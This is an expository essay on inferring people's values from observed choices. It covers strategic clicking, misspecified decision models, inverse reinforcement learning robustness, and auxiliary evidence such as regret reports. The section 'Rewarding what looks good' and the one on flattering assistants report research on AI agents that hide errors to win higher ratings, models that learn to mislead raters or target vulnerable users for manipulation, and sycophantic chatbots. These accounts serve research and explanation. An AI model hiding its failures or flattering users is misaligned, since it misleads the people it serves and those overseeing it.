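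Only one person's willingness to speak had changed, but an observer who went by public behaviour would have inferred first that nearly everyone supported the government, and then that most of them had changed their minds at the same time. Watching the group for longer before the collapse would have strengthened the first mistake. A secret ballot might have corrected it by removing the reason to pretend.

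Recommendation systems give users a different reason to disguise their tastes, since each click affects what they see next. Sarah Cen, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), with 750 participants and a music player they had built. People who were told that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who were told that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they acted strategically on real platforms, some by ignoring things they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of the same.

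In *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata modelled how users could distort a platform's data by choosing content to influence their later recommendations. Users in their model exaggerate what sets them apart from people with other tastes. Someone with a minority taste may avoid even popular items they enjoy, for fear that the system will classify them as a mainstream user and stop recommending what they like best. A platform that treated clicks as a direct record of what users enjoy would then underestimate how much its users have in common.

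Strategic clicks can still be good evidence if the observer recognises that they are strategic. A user who skips a tempting video to keep such videos out of tomorrow's feed resembles Beth, who took a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The skip is poor evidence of how much they would enjoy the video but good evidence of the feed they want. But to interpret the skip, the platform has to know how users think its algorithm works, and users may be wrong about that.

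### Rewarding what looks good

People can also be sincere but misinformed about what they are choosing. The false fat label misled the woman about her crisps, and an AI system can likewise mislead the people who rate its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean that it never tried the installation or that it failed and hid the error.

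This can go wrong, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose that an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −8 because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance that a failure was hidden, and so values the log at 0.25 × −8 = −2.

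| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 | (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any errors | (6 − 8) / 2 = −1 | (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 |
| Does not try | 0 | −2 |

Hiding errors is the worst option for the user but gets the best ratings, even though the rater is honest and wants the right thing. Training on those ratings would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. If the rater instead put the chance of a hidden failure above five in eight, an empty log would look worse than a visible error, and the agent would get better ratings by showing its errors.

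Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the agent earns higher ratings by making people overestimate its work more. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, which they call *overjustification*. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a distrustful rater may think the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

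They prove that if the rater chooses by the softmax rule and a given outcome always looks the same to the rater, such training can go wrong only in these ways. When the top-rated policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy is not top-rated, the top-rated policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A natural remedy is to include the rater's limited view in the decision model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, and the agent learned the best behaviour in three of them. But they consider one of those successes lucky, because even a correct model of the rater can leave the values undetermined. For example, suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, and the rater values this log at 6 and thinks each setting equally likely. Success could be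 worth 6 under either setting, or it could be worth 2 when the agent was not set to hide errors and 10 when it was. The ratings would be the same in both cases, but under the second set of values the agent might do best to hide its errors.

Experiments with real raters support the basic concern. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would have thought the model had improved.

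### Flattering assistants

People rating advice about their own lives may prefer a reply that flatters them, even when they know everything relevant about it. AI researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

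OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. The company thought that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed, so the case does not prove that the ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

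The warning signs before the release came from some expert testers, who thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard tests looked good. The company acted on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured the same immediate liking more precisely. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

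Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. If manipulation raised approval among those users by 50 percentage points, overall approval would rise by only one point, which a developer might welcome as an improvement. Safety training and filtering the training data with other models helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

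Later experiments with real people show that flattery can affect both their ratings and their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated these replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

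Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025). Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people more extreme and more certain in their views. Participants enjoyed talking to it more than to a chatbot that challenged them. They also tended to think the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased, and if people don't notice flattery, they can't allow for it in their ratings.

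### What more data corrects

Recording more choices averages out a distortion that pushes different choices in different directions and doesn't depend on which option is on offer, but it doesn't remove one that pushes every choice the same way.

In the installation example, a larger sample can make the observer more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose the rater values an empty log at −2 and a visible error at −5. With the rationality parameter at 1, they pick the empty log 95% of the time. If the empty log conceals a failure, a fully informed rater would pick it only 5% of the time. The observer's estimate of 95% would then be 90 percentage points too high, yet its standard error would fall from about 2 percentage points after 100 comparisons to about 0.2 after 10,000.

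| Source of distortion | Does more data of the same kind remove it? | What else an observer could record |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger or weather | Partly, if the choices cover all conditions evenly | Time and temperature, and later returns |
| Mood while learning about an option | Only if good and bad moods are spread evenly across the options | Mood when the person first tried each option |
| Fatigue | Yes for scattered slips, no for a consistent lean | Hours worked before each decision |
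| Anchors | Random ones largely cancel out in comparisons between products; a shared one does not | Choices made after a different number |
| Defaults | No | Choices made under a different default |
| Social pressure or strategic clicks | No | Anonymous choices, and what users believe about the algorithm |
| Raters' limited view, or flattery | No | Ratings by people who can see the full outcome or have no stake in the advice |

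It is hard to sample choices evenly across different levels of hunger and kinds of weather, because these conditions also influence when people choose. If cold days prompt people to order coats, a shop's records will contain too many orders from cold days, even if they cover many years.

Averaging can give the wrong answer even when an observer has every evening on record. Suppose that crisps really do comfort the woman when she is stressed. On the 30% of evenings when she is stressed, eating them is better than leaving them by 5, and on the others it is worse by 1. The average advantage of eating them is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. But under softmax choice, she would eat them on 99% of stressed evenings and 27% of the others, or 49% overall. An observer who ignored her stress would therefore infer that leaving them was slightly better. The observer could correct this error by recording which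 evenings were stressful, but not by watching her for another year.

Waiting for people's later opinions, as OpenAI proposed, should help with replies that please users at first but disappoint them later. It may help less when a reply has changed the standard people judge it by. If a chatbot persuades someone that a quarrel was entirely their friend's fault, they may still be satisfied with the advice months later, after losing the friend.

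## How much a slightly wrong model of the chooser distorts the result

Nobody can record every mood, default and false belief behind a choice, so it matters whether small errors in a decision model cause only small errors in the inferred values. If they do, researchers can expect better estimates as they refine their models. If not, even a model that predicts people's choices well may get their values badly wrong.

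Suppose the woman makes some choices carelessly and others carefully. Researchers often describe how noisy choices are with a *temperature*, which is 1 divided by the rationality parameter, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. If one of two options is better by 1, softmax choice predicts that she picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of 0.25. An observer who assumes a temperature of 1 throughout will infer a difference of 1 from the careless choices and 4 from the careful ones.

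Both inferences favour the right option, but comparing them can mislead the observer. Suppose she chooses snacks carelessly and hotels carefully, and that crisps are worth 1.5 to her and a quiet room 1. She takes the crisps 82% of the time and the quiet room 98% of the time. The observer infers values of 1.5 and 4, and would wrongly give up her crisps to get her a quiet room.

Horter and colleagues vary the rationality parameter for this reason. They use a language model to estimate the probability that a rating reflects a bias, and lower the parameter towards 0 as that probability rises. In their tests, the biased answer won three out of four comparisons in the training data, yet their chatbot favoured unbiased answers more often than one trained in the usual way. They could calibrate the bias detector on 20 labelled examples of each bias because the questions had right answers, but nobody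 has such labels for everyday choices like eating crisps in the evening.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating someone's rationality does more harm than underestimating it, so when in doubt it is safer to assume that people are less rational. Suppose an observer is deciding whether leaving the crisps is better by 1 or eating them is better by 1, and leaving them is really better. Seeing the person eat them one evening multiplies the odds on the wrong answer by 2.7 if the observer sets the rationality parameter to 1, but by 55 if they set it to 4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar asymmetry. Wrongly assuming that people are trying to teach the machine leads to worse results than wrongly assuming that they are only doing the task.

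### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors each standard decision model is robust to. They compare f, the model the observer assumes, with g, the model the person follows. The observer sees the policy that g produces from the true reward function, then looks for a reward function from which f would produce the same policy. The assumed model is robust to the error if every such reward function is equivalent to the true one.

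Two reward functions can be equivalent by a weaker or a stricter standard. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best policies. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when a machine cannot carry out the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

Besides optimal and softmax choice, they analyse *maximum causal entropy*, a model in which a person gets a bonus at every step for being unpredictable. Such a person may turn down the best option because a worse one leaves more to choose from later. If the observer has the discount rate and the environment right, an error in the decision model is harmless in exactly these cases:

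| Assumed model | The best policies come out right if the person really | The whole ranking comes out right if the person really |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | (no error is harmless) | (no guarantee even without an error) |
| Softmax | takes every action sometimes, and takes the best ones most often | follows softmax at another temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple description) | follows the same model with a different bonus |

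The top row shows that an observer who assumes people never slip has no guarantee. An observer who assumes softmax does much better on the weaker standard. That guarantee holds even if the person is noisier on some evenings than on others, or follows quite a different rule, as long as the best action in each situation is also the most frequent. This condition allows for carelessness, but not for a bias strong enough to change what someone usually does. If the woman would be better off leaving the crisps but present bias makes her eat them on 73% of evenings, the guarantee no longer applies.

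A softmax model meets the stricter standard only if it is wrong about nothing except the temperature, and the true temperature is the same in every situation. Her temperature differs between snacks and hotel rooms, so the observer wrongly ranks a quiet room without crisps above a noisy room with them.

### Discount rates and beliefs that are slightly off

If the observer has the wrong discount rate or misunderstands how actions lead to outcomes, none of the three models guarantees even the right best policies. In proving this, Skalse and Abate counted any difference between two reward functions, however slight, as a failure. They presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to nearly correct policies.

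Skalse and Abate (2024) returned to the question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a measure of the distance between two reward functions. The measure ignores everything about a reward function that does not affect how it ranks policies, including its overall scale. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. Nearly all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an observer who can only guarantee being within 0.5 of the true reward function could do as well by guessing.

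An assumed model f is *ε-robust to misspecification* with the true model g if it meets four conditions:

- whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart
- whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart
- f can produce every policy that g can produce
- f and g are different models

The first condition matters most, since R₂ is what the person wants and R₁ is what the observer infers. For softmax and maximum causal entropy, the model is ε-robust exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that changes each reward function by at most ε. A bias therefore distorts the inference only slightly if it makes people behave like unbiased people with slightly different values.

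A model with the wrong discount rate fails this test. In all three standard models, reward shaping at the assumed discount rate does not change the predicted behaviour. Any model with this property is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the person's real discount rate differs at all from the assumed one. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, whatever discount rate is used to compare the results.

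The crisps example shows why. Let u be the worth of the taste and c the harm of the bad night. The observer assumes that the woman counts harm tomorrow at 0.95 of the same harm today, but she counts it at 0.9. From her 73%, the observer concludes that u − 0.95c = 1. One solution is u = −94 and c = −100, which would mean she loathes the taste but loves a bad night. At her real discount rate, eating the crisps would then be worth −94 + 90 = −4, and the observer would tell her not to eat them.

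The distortion is large because a small error in the discount rate is multiplied by an implausibly large reward. If the observer knows that the harm lies between 0 and 10, the resulting error is at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and eating the crisps still has the higher value. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions in this way may restore some guarantees, but the observer has to be sure that the true one is among them.

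Wrong beliefs about the environment cause the same failure. Suppose a model predicts the same behaviour however an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. If the observer is wrong at all about the chances of those outcomes, the model is again not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. One of the paper's examples is a slippery floor, where someone who steps to the right is equally likely to land straight ahead or on either diagonal. Rewards of 1, 1 and 1 for those three landings have the same average as rewards of −1, 2 and 2, so the walker behaves the same under both. On a dry floor, where every step lands straight ahead, the first set of rewards favours stepping right and the second discourages it.

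These theorems concern guarantees, which a single unusual pair of reward functions can break, so they do not show that the typical error is large. If a researcher can specify a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95% probability, and the model is robust within that set, the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

### Small errors in choice frequencies

An observer's model may also be slightly wrong about how often a person makes each choice. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is ε-robust to every error of up to δ in the policy if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. A model is continuous if small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, as they do in softmax and maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model meets the robustness condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above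 0 if the candidates include every reward function of some fixed size.

Softmax predicts that the woman eats the crisps on 50.25% of evenings if eating them is better by 0.01, and on 49.75% if it is worse by 0.01, so opposite rankings change the predicted frequency by only half a percentage point. The choice matters little to someone so close to indifferent, but excluding small reward functions does not restore the guarantee, because a large reward function can still consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

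Small errors in the model can distort the estimate more when a person almost always chooses the same option. Suppose the woman is inattentive 2% of the time and then picks at random, but the observer's model leaves this out. If one option is better by 1, her rate of choosing it falls from 73.1% to 72.6%, and the observer infers a difference of 0.98. If it is better by 10, perhaps because the other option contains something she is allergic to, the rate falls from almost 100% to 99%, and the observer infers a difference of 4.6, less than half the true value.

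### When better models do give better values

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a worst case but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It measures the error in a decision model by its KL divergence from the truth, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It measures the error in the values by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

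The paper's negative theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as pressure on a pedal. It holds for any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any limit, however small, on how far the model diverges from the decision-maker. Within that limit, there is always some decision-maker for whom exactly those actions are the most likely, yet inferring that person's values with the assumed model gives a squared error more than half the largest possible.

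Such a decision-maker has to be very odd. In their example, the person behaves as the observer assumes, except for an enormous attraction to a sliver of actions around the recorded one, and only if their reward parameter is extreme. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that would exclude such people, and settled on *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that as chocolate becomes more valuable to someone, they never go back to preferring vanilla. Under this condition,

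average squared error in the values ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average on the right covers only the situations the person meets. The constant c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward parameter moves away from its best value. In the two-option softmax model, c is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of the likelier option in the most lopsided choice the observer allows for. c is about 0.2 when P is 73% and 0.01 when P is 99%, so the multiplier 2/c rises from about 10 to 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for choices where one option is almost always picked, which is where the woman's lapses did the most damage.

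Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount rate grows at most in proportion to the error in the rate, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.95, their formula allows a divergence of up to 40. By comparison, predicting that someone will choose an option 27% of the time when they choose it 73% of the time gives a divergence of only 0.46. The bound guarantees that the divergence vanishes as the assumed rate approaches the true one, but it is too loose to show that a realistic error is harmless.

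Skalse and Abate found no guarantee of this kind for discount rates because they allowed for several reward functions that fit equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify just one. In the crisps example, that assumption keeps the error small. If the observer knows from the harmless crisps that the taste is worth 3, using 0.95 instead of 0.9 changes the inferred harm only from 2.2 to 2.1. Skalse and Abate object that real data seldom identify a single reward function, and that two sets of parameters can be close together while ranking policies in opposite orders. Both points are fair, but watching people in more varied circumstances could remedy the first.

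Newer results give favourable bounds for narrower kinds of error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an error in measuring someone's choice frequencies is multiplied in the inferred rewards by 1/(1 − γ), among other factors, where γ is the discount factor. This multiplier is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner with an inexact model of a partly hidden environment. The resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the error in the learner's beliefs, so cutting that error to a quarter halves the bias. Neither result covers cases where the model leaves out people's own biases.

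Hong and colleagues tested their optimistic view on simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip on a grid, or who were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew with the error in the model, without sudden jumps. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and had a program infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect piloting inferred the pad's location poorly. Its estimate improved as the researchers blended in a model trained on the players' real flights.

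This was an easy test, because there was only one number to infer and every blend contained some of the right answer. Researchers who study people's values may leave a bias out of their model altogether. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that the accuracy of the inference depended far more on whether biased people were treated as merely noisy than on which bias they had.

### Options the person never considered

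An observer can understand how someone chooses but be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

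The experiments used simulated grids with patches of lava. A robot watched a person take the best route on their list of routes, inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys, and then planned its own route. Regret is how much worse the robot did than a robot that knew the person's list.

| Where the best route appeared | The robot's list, compared with the person's | Average regret |
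|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Left out some routes | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Had extra routes | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Did both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Had extra routes | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Did both | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the robot did. Freedman and colleagues also prove that regret averages zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are just as likely to be swapped.

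The error in the last row is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst item on the robot's list. Suppose the woman wants to avoid salt, but a petrol station has only crisps and even saltier pork scratchings, so she buys the crisps. If a robot thinks she could have had crisps, an apple or unsalted nuts, it will infer that she likes salt. In the simulations, regret in such cases reached 24.7.

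Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a long list of options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming too many options, so the advice reduces the worst errors while causing some milder ones.

### Long plans seen in short glimpses

Mistakes about a person's plans are especially hard to spot. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A program that has the right goal but wrongly predicts two days off gets only 98% right, so the wrong explanation appears to fit the person's behaviour better.

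The available records make this worse because companies mostly have short snapshots of many people. Two students may behave differently on a given day because they want different things, or because they have reached different stages of the same plan. Even a long online history may include months of reading course notes but not the exam or internship that made the reading worthwhile.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated inferring the preferences of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last possible day. One model allowed for random noise but not for present bias. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to Alice caring less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. When she did the work, that probability jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could account for the whole sequence only by treating her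 choices as very noisy. A model that also allowed for present bias never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

### What would test the inferred values

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that the inferred values are correct, because a large mistake about what someone wants may affect very few of their choices. Changing the circumstances is a better test. For example, if a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50 of a boring task, someone who enjoys the task will ignore it, while someone who wants the goal will take it.

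Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use changes of this kind to guide the inference. Their program starts with an expert's demonstrations in each available environment, then collects more wherever they should reveal the most about rewards that affect its plans. It needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as other methods to learn rewards that worked equally well across the environments. If the expert is imperfect, or the program assumes the wrong temperature, their guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. That error is tolerable when a skilled operator is teaching a robot, but it could be large for someone who acts against their own interests most evenings.

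A program can also pass this test and still be wrong about the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many circumstances. Yet an assistant that respected his values would presumably not offer him cigarettes at random moments.

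Checking the theory about Bob therefore requires a standard other than predictive accuracy. In a laboratory, experimenters can give people goals and test whether the program infers them without being told, much as Hong and colleagues did with the landing pad. Researchers can't assign Bob his values, so they would need something else to compare the program's inference with. Steinhardt and Evans mention the view that people's choices reflect their values better after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. On that view, a researcher could let Bob try several months without cigarettes, ask him to choose again, and compare his answer with what the program had inferred.

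## Combining choices with other evidence about welfare

Bob's answer after several months without cigarettes would be auxiliary evidence, which is evidence about a person's values that doesn't come from the choices an observer is trying to interpret. Other examples are survey answers, response times and advance commitments. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan use sonar as an analogy for inferring what people want. A submarine commander knows only how long each pulse of sound took to return, and needs physics to convert those times into distances because temperature, pressure and salinity change the speed of sound in water. Similarly, an observer needs psychology to infer what people want from a record of their clicks, but most psychological theories predict only the direction of an effect, not its size.

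Their first proposal is to compare behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on a post takes less thought than reading it to the end. If people often click on one kind of post but seldom finish it, their clicks are poor evidence that they value it. Where the two behaviours agree, a platform can probably trust its ordinary predictions.

The platform could also give more weight to deliberate behaviour, but even the most deliberate behaviour on record may be partly automatic. Suppose psychologists rate automaticity from 0 to 10, and users favour their own group by 12 percentage points in behaviour rated 8 and by 9 points in behaviour rated 6. The bias disappears at 0 if it falls by 1.5 points with each step down the scale, but 3.8 points remain if it shrinks by a quarter every two steps. Both curves fit the data, so the platform needs a theory of automatic behaviour to choose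 between them.

The second proposal is to survey a small number of people and apply the results to everyone. If a survey found that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of crisps a week and that 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, a smart pantry could apply those findings to owners who weren't surveyed. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise suggest that a little auxiliary data could help a platform learn which of its content is more like crisps and which more like salad.

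A rule that predicts regret from survey answers works only if the people surveyed resemble the rest and the pattern of regret stays the same. Each combination of owner type and food also needs enough answers. If 2,000 answers are spread evenly over 200 combinations, each has ten, and a regret rate of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Acting on the rule can also change the pattern, since owners who regretted eating large bags may have no regrets once the pantry stocks small ones.

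Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not expect perfect results. They point out that engineers improved search engines even though nobody fully understood what searchers were thinking. The engineers allowed for people's tendency to click on results near the top, which eye-tracking studies had measured. Likewise, a pantry that only treated the crisps as a doubtful case would be an improvement.

### What a report of regret adds

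Auxiliary evidence can help when choices fit two explanations equally well. Suppose an observer thinks the woman either values the crisps or eats them automatically, and both explanations predict that she eats them on nine evenings in ten. Each evening that she eats them multiplies the odds between the explanations by 0.9/0.9, and each evening that she doesn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.1. Even odds therefore stay even, however many evenings the observer watches.

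The observer then asks her the next day whether she regrets eating them. Suppose she would say yes with probability 0.2 if she values the crisps and 0.7 if she eats them automatically. If she does say yes, the probability that she eats them automatically rises from 50% to

0.7 / (0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 78%

If she says no, it falls to 0.3 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 27%, a larger change than observing any number of evenings could produce.

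Now suppose that her doctor is asking, and that many people who value crisps would feel obliged to express regret. If this raises the 0.2 to 0.5, the same answer brings the probability to only 0.7 / (0.5 + 0.7), or about 58%.

The calculation depends on how often each kind of person reports regret, which researchers can't learn from watching the woman eat. They could measure it if they had one group known to value crisps and another known to eat them automatically. But they would need some other way of telling the groups apart, which was the original problem. They may be able to find clear cases, such as people who finish a bag while absorbed in a film and can't remember doing so, and assume that less clear cases are similar.

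A second report of regret raises the probability of automatic eating from 78% to 92% if it is independent of the first, but leaves it at 78% if she is only repeating what she said yesterday.

### A common format for many kinds of feedback

The same updating can combine many sources of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a softmax choice from a set of options, where each option stands for something a robot could do. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. If someone tells it not to go into the water, standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. A row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what someone wants, because they took the trouble to line them up.

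For n pieces of feedback, the combined formula is

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ·r(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢ·r(c)), with the product running over the pieces of feedback and each sum over the options available for that piece

Here r(c) is the reward of whatever the option c stands for. Each source has its own rationality parameter βᵢ, so the robot can treat a careful comparison as better evidence than a hurried push. It can also work out which question would be most informative. In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough estimate of the reward. The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative, since people seldom switch a robot off when a small correction would be enough.

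The formula assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed. Repeated reports of regret break this assumption, and so does a bad mood that affects both what someone does and what they say about it. The formula also assumes that all the feedback reflects one reward function. If the woman's eating follows a craving and her words express a reflective judgement, the formula will combine them into one estimate that may describe neither. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

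### Anchoring other behaviour to one trusted signal

If a platform can trust one behaviour as a sign of what users value, it may be able to infer what other behaviours mean. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried this with Twitter's recommended notifications in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They chose the "See less often" button as their *anchor*, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value, and used it to estimate how strongly other behaviours, such as clicking and replying, indicate value.

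As an invented example, suppose users do not value half of their notifications and press the button on 1% of all notifications. They must then press it on 2% of those they don't value. If they press it on 1.4% of the notifications they have clicked on, dividing 1.4 by 2 suggests that they do not value 70% of these. That is higher than the 50% for all notifications, so a click would seem to be a sign that users don't value a notification.

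An early version of the model made this kind of error on the real data. It estimated that a clicked notification had a 32% chance of being valuable, below the 50% the researchers had assumed for notifications in general. They realised that people often click to find out what a tweet is about before dismissing it. In the invented example, if people press the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they click on, the unwanted share is 1.4/4, or 35%, and a click becomes a good sign. When the researchers added this link to the real model, the estimate rose to 65%.

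The method depends on three assumptions. Pressing the button must depend on whether the user values the tweet, whatever else the user has done. Pressing it must not influence the other behaviours, and a press must be equally strong evidence whether or not the user has already opened the tweet. The researchers also needed to estimate how often people click on things they do not value. To do this, they assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by the algorithm were valuable, a step they describe as a rough heuristic.

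| What the user did | Estimated chance that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked on it | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Followed a link | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The order is mostly plausible. In the model, a long stay in the app was also strong evidence of value if the user had come in by opening the notification, but not if they were already in the app when they clicked the notification.

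The last row shows the main weakness of this anchor. People press "See less often" when something annoys them, but rarely on a video they can't stop watching. The model could therefore count a long session that someone regrets as strong evidence of value. For the woman's crisps, the equivalent anchor would be returning a bag to the shop, which might identify a flavour she dislikes but not one she eats too much of. A button marked "I wish I hadn't watched this" would be a better anchor for temptation, if people used it honestly.

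Milli and colleagues accept that the choice of anchor partly defines what "value" means in the model. They also considered positive feedback as an anchor, but people sometimes mark a tweet as a favourite only to bookmark it or end a conversation.

### Whether people come back

Someone who regrets an evening's scrolling may stay away for a while. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed inferring value from when people return to a platform, not from what they do there. They assume that a tempting visit makes people more likely to return soon afterwards, while a valuable visit raises the chance of returning by less but for longer.

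In their model, the rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁k₁·exp(−k₁(t − t′)) + a₂k₂·exp(−k₂(t − t′))], with the sum running over earlier visits at times t′

The base rate is μ. The pull of impulse is a₁, which fades at rate k₁, and the pull of value is a₂, which fades at the slower rate k₂. Each a is also the average number of further visits that the pull directly causes. Using the fading rates from their simulations, 4 and 1, and treating a unit of time as a day, we can compare a tempting visit (a₁ = 0.5, a₂ = 0.1) with a valuable one (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.5):

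| Time since the visit | Added visits per day after a tempting visit | Added visits per day after a valuable visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Each of the two visits directly causes 0.6 further visits on average, so a platform that only counted returns could not tell them apart. They differ in when those further visits happen. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a long enough record determines how much of each pull a given kind of content has, provided that the two pulls fade at different rates and users have seen varied enough content.

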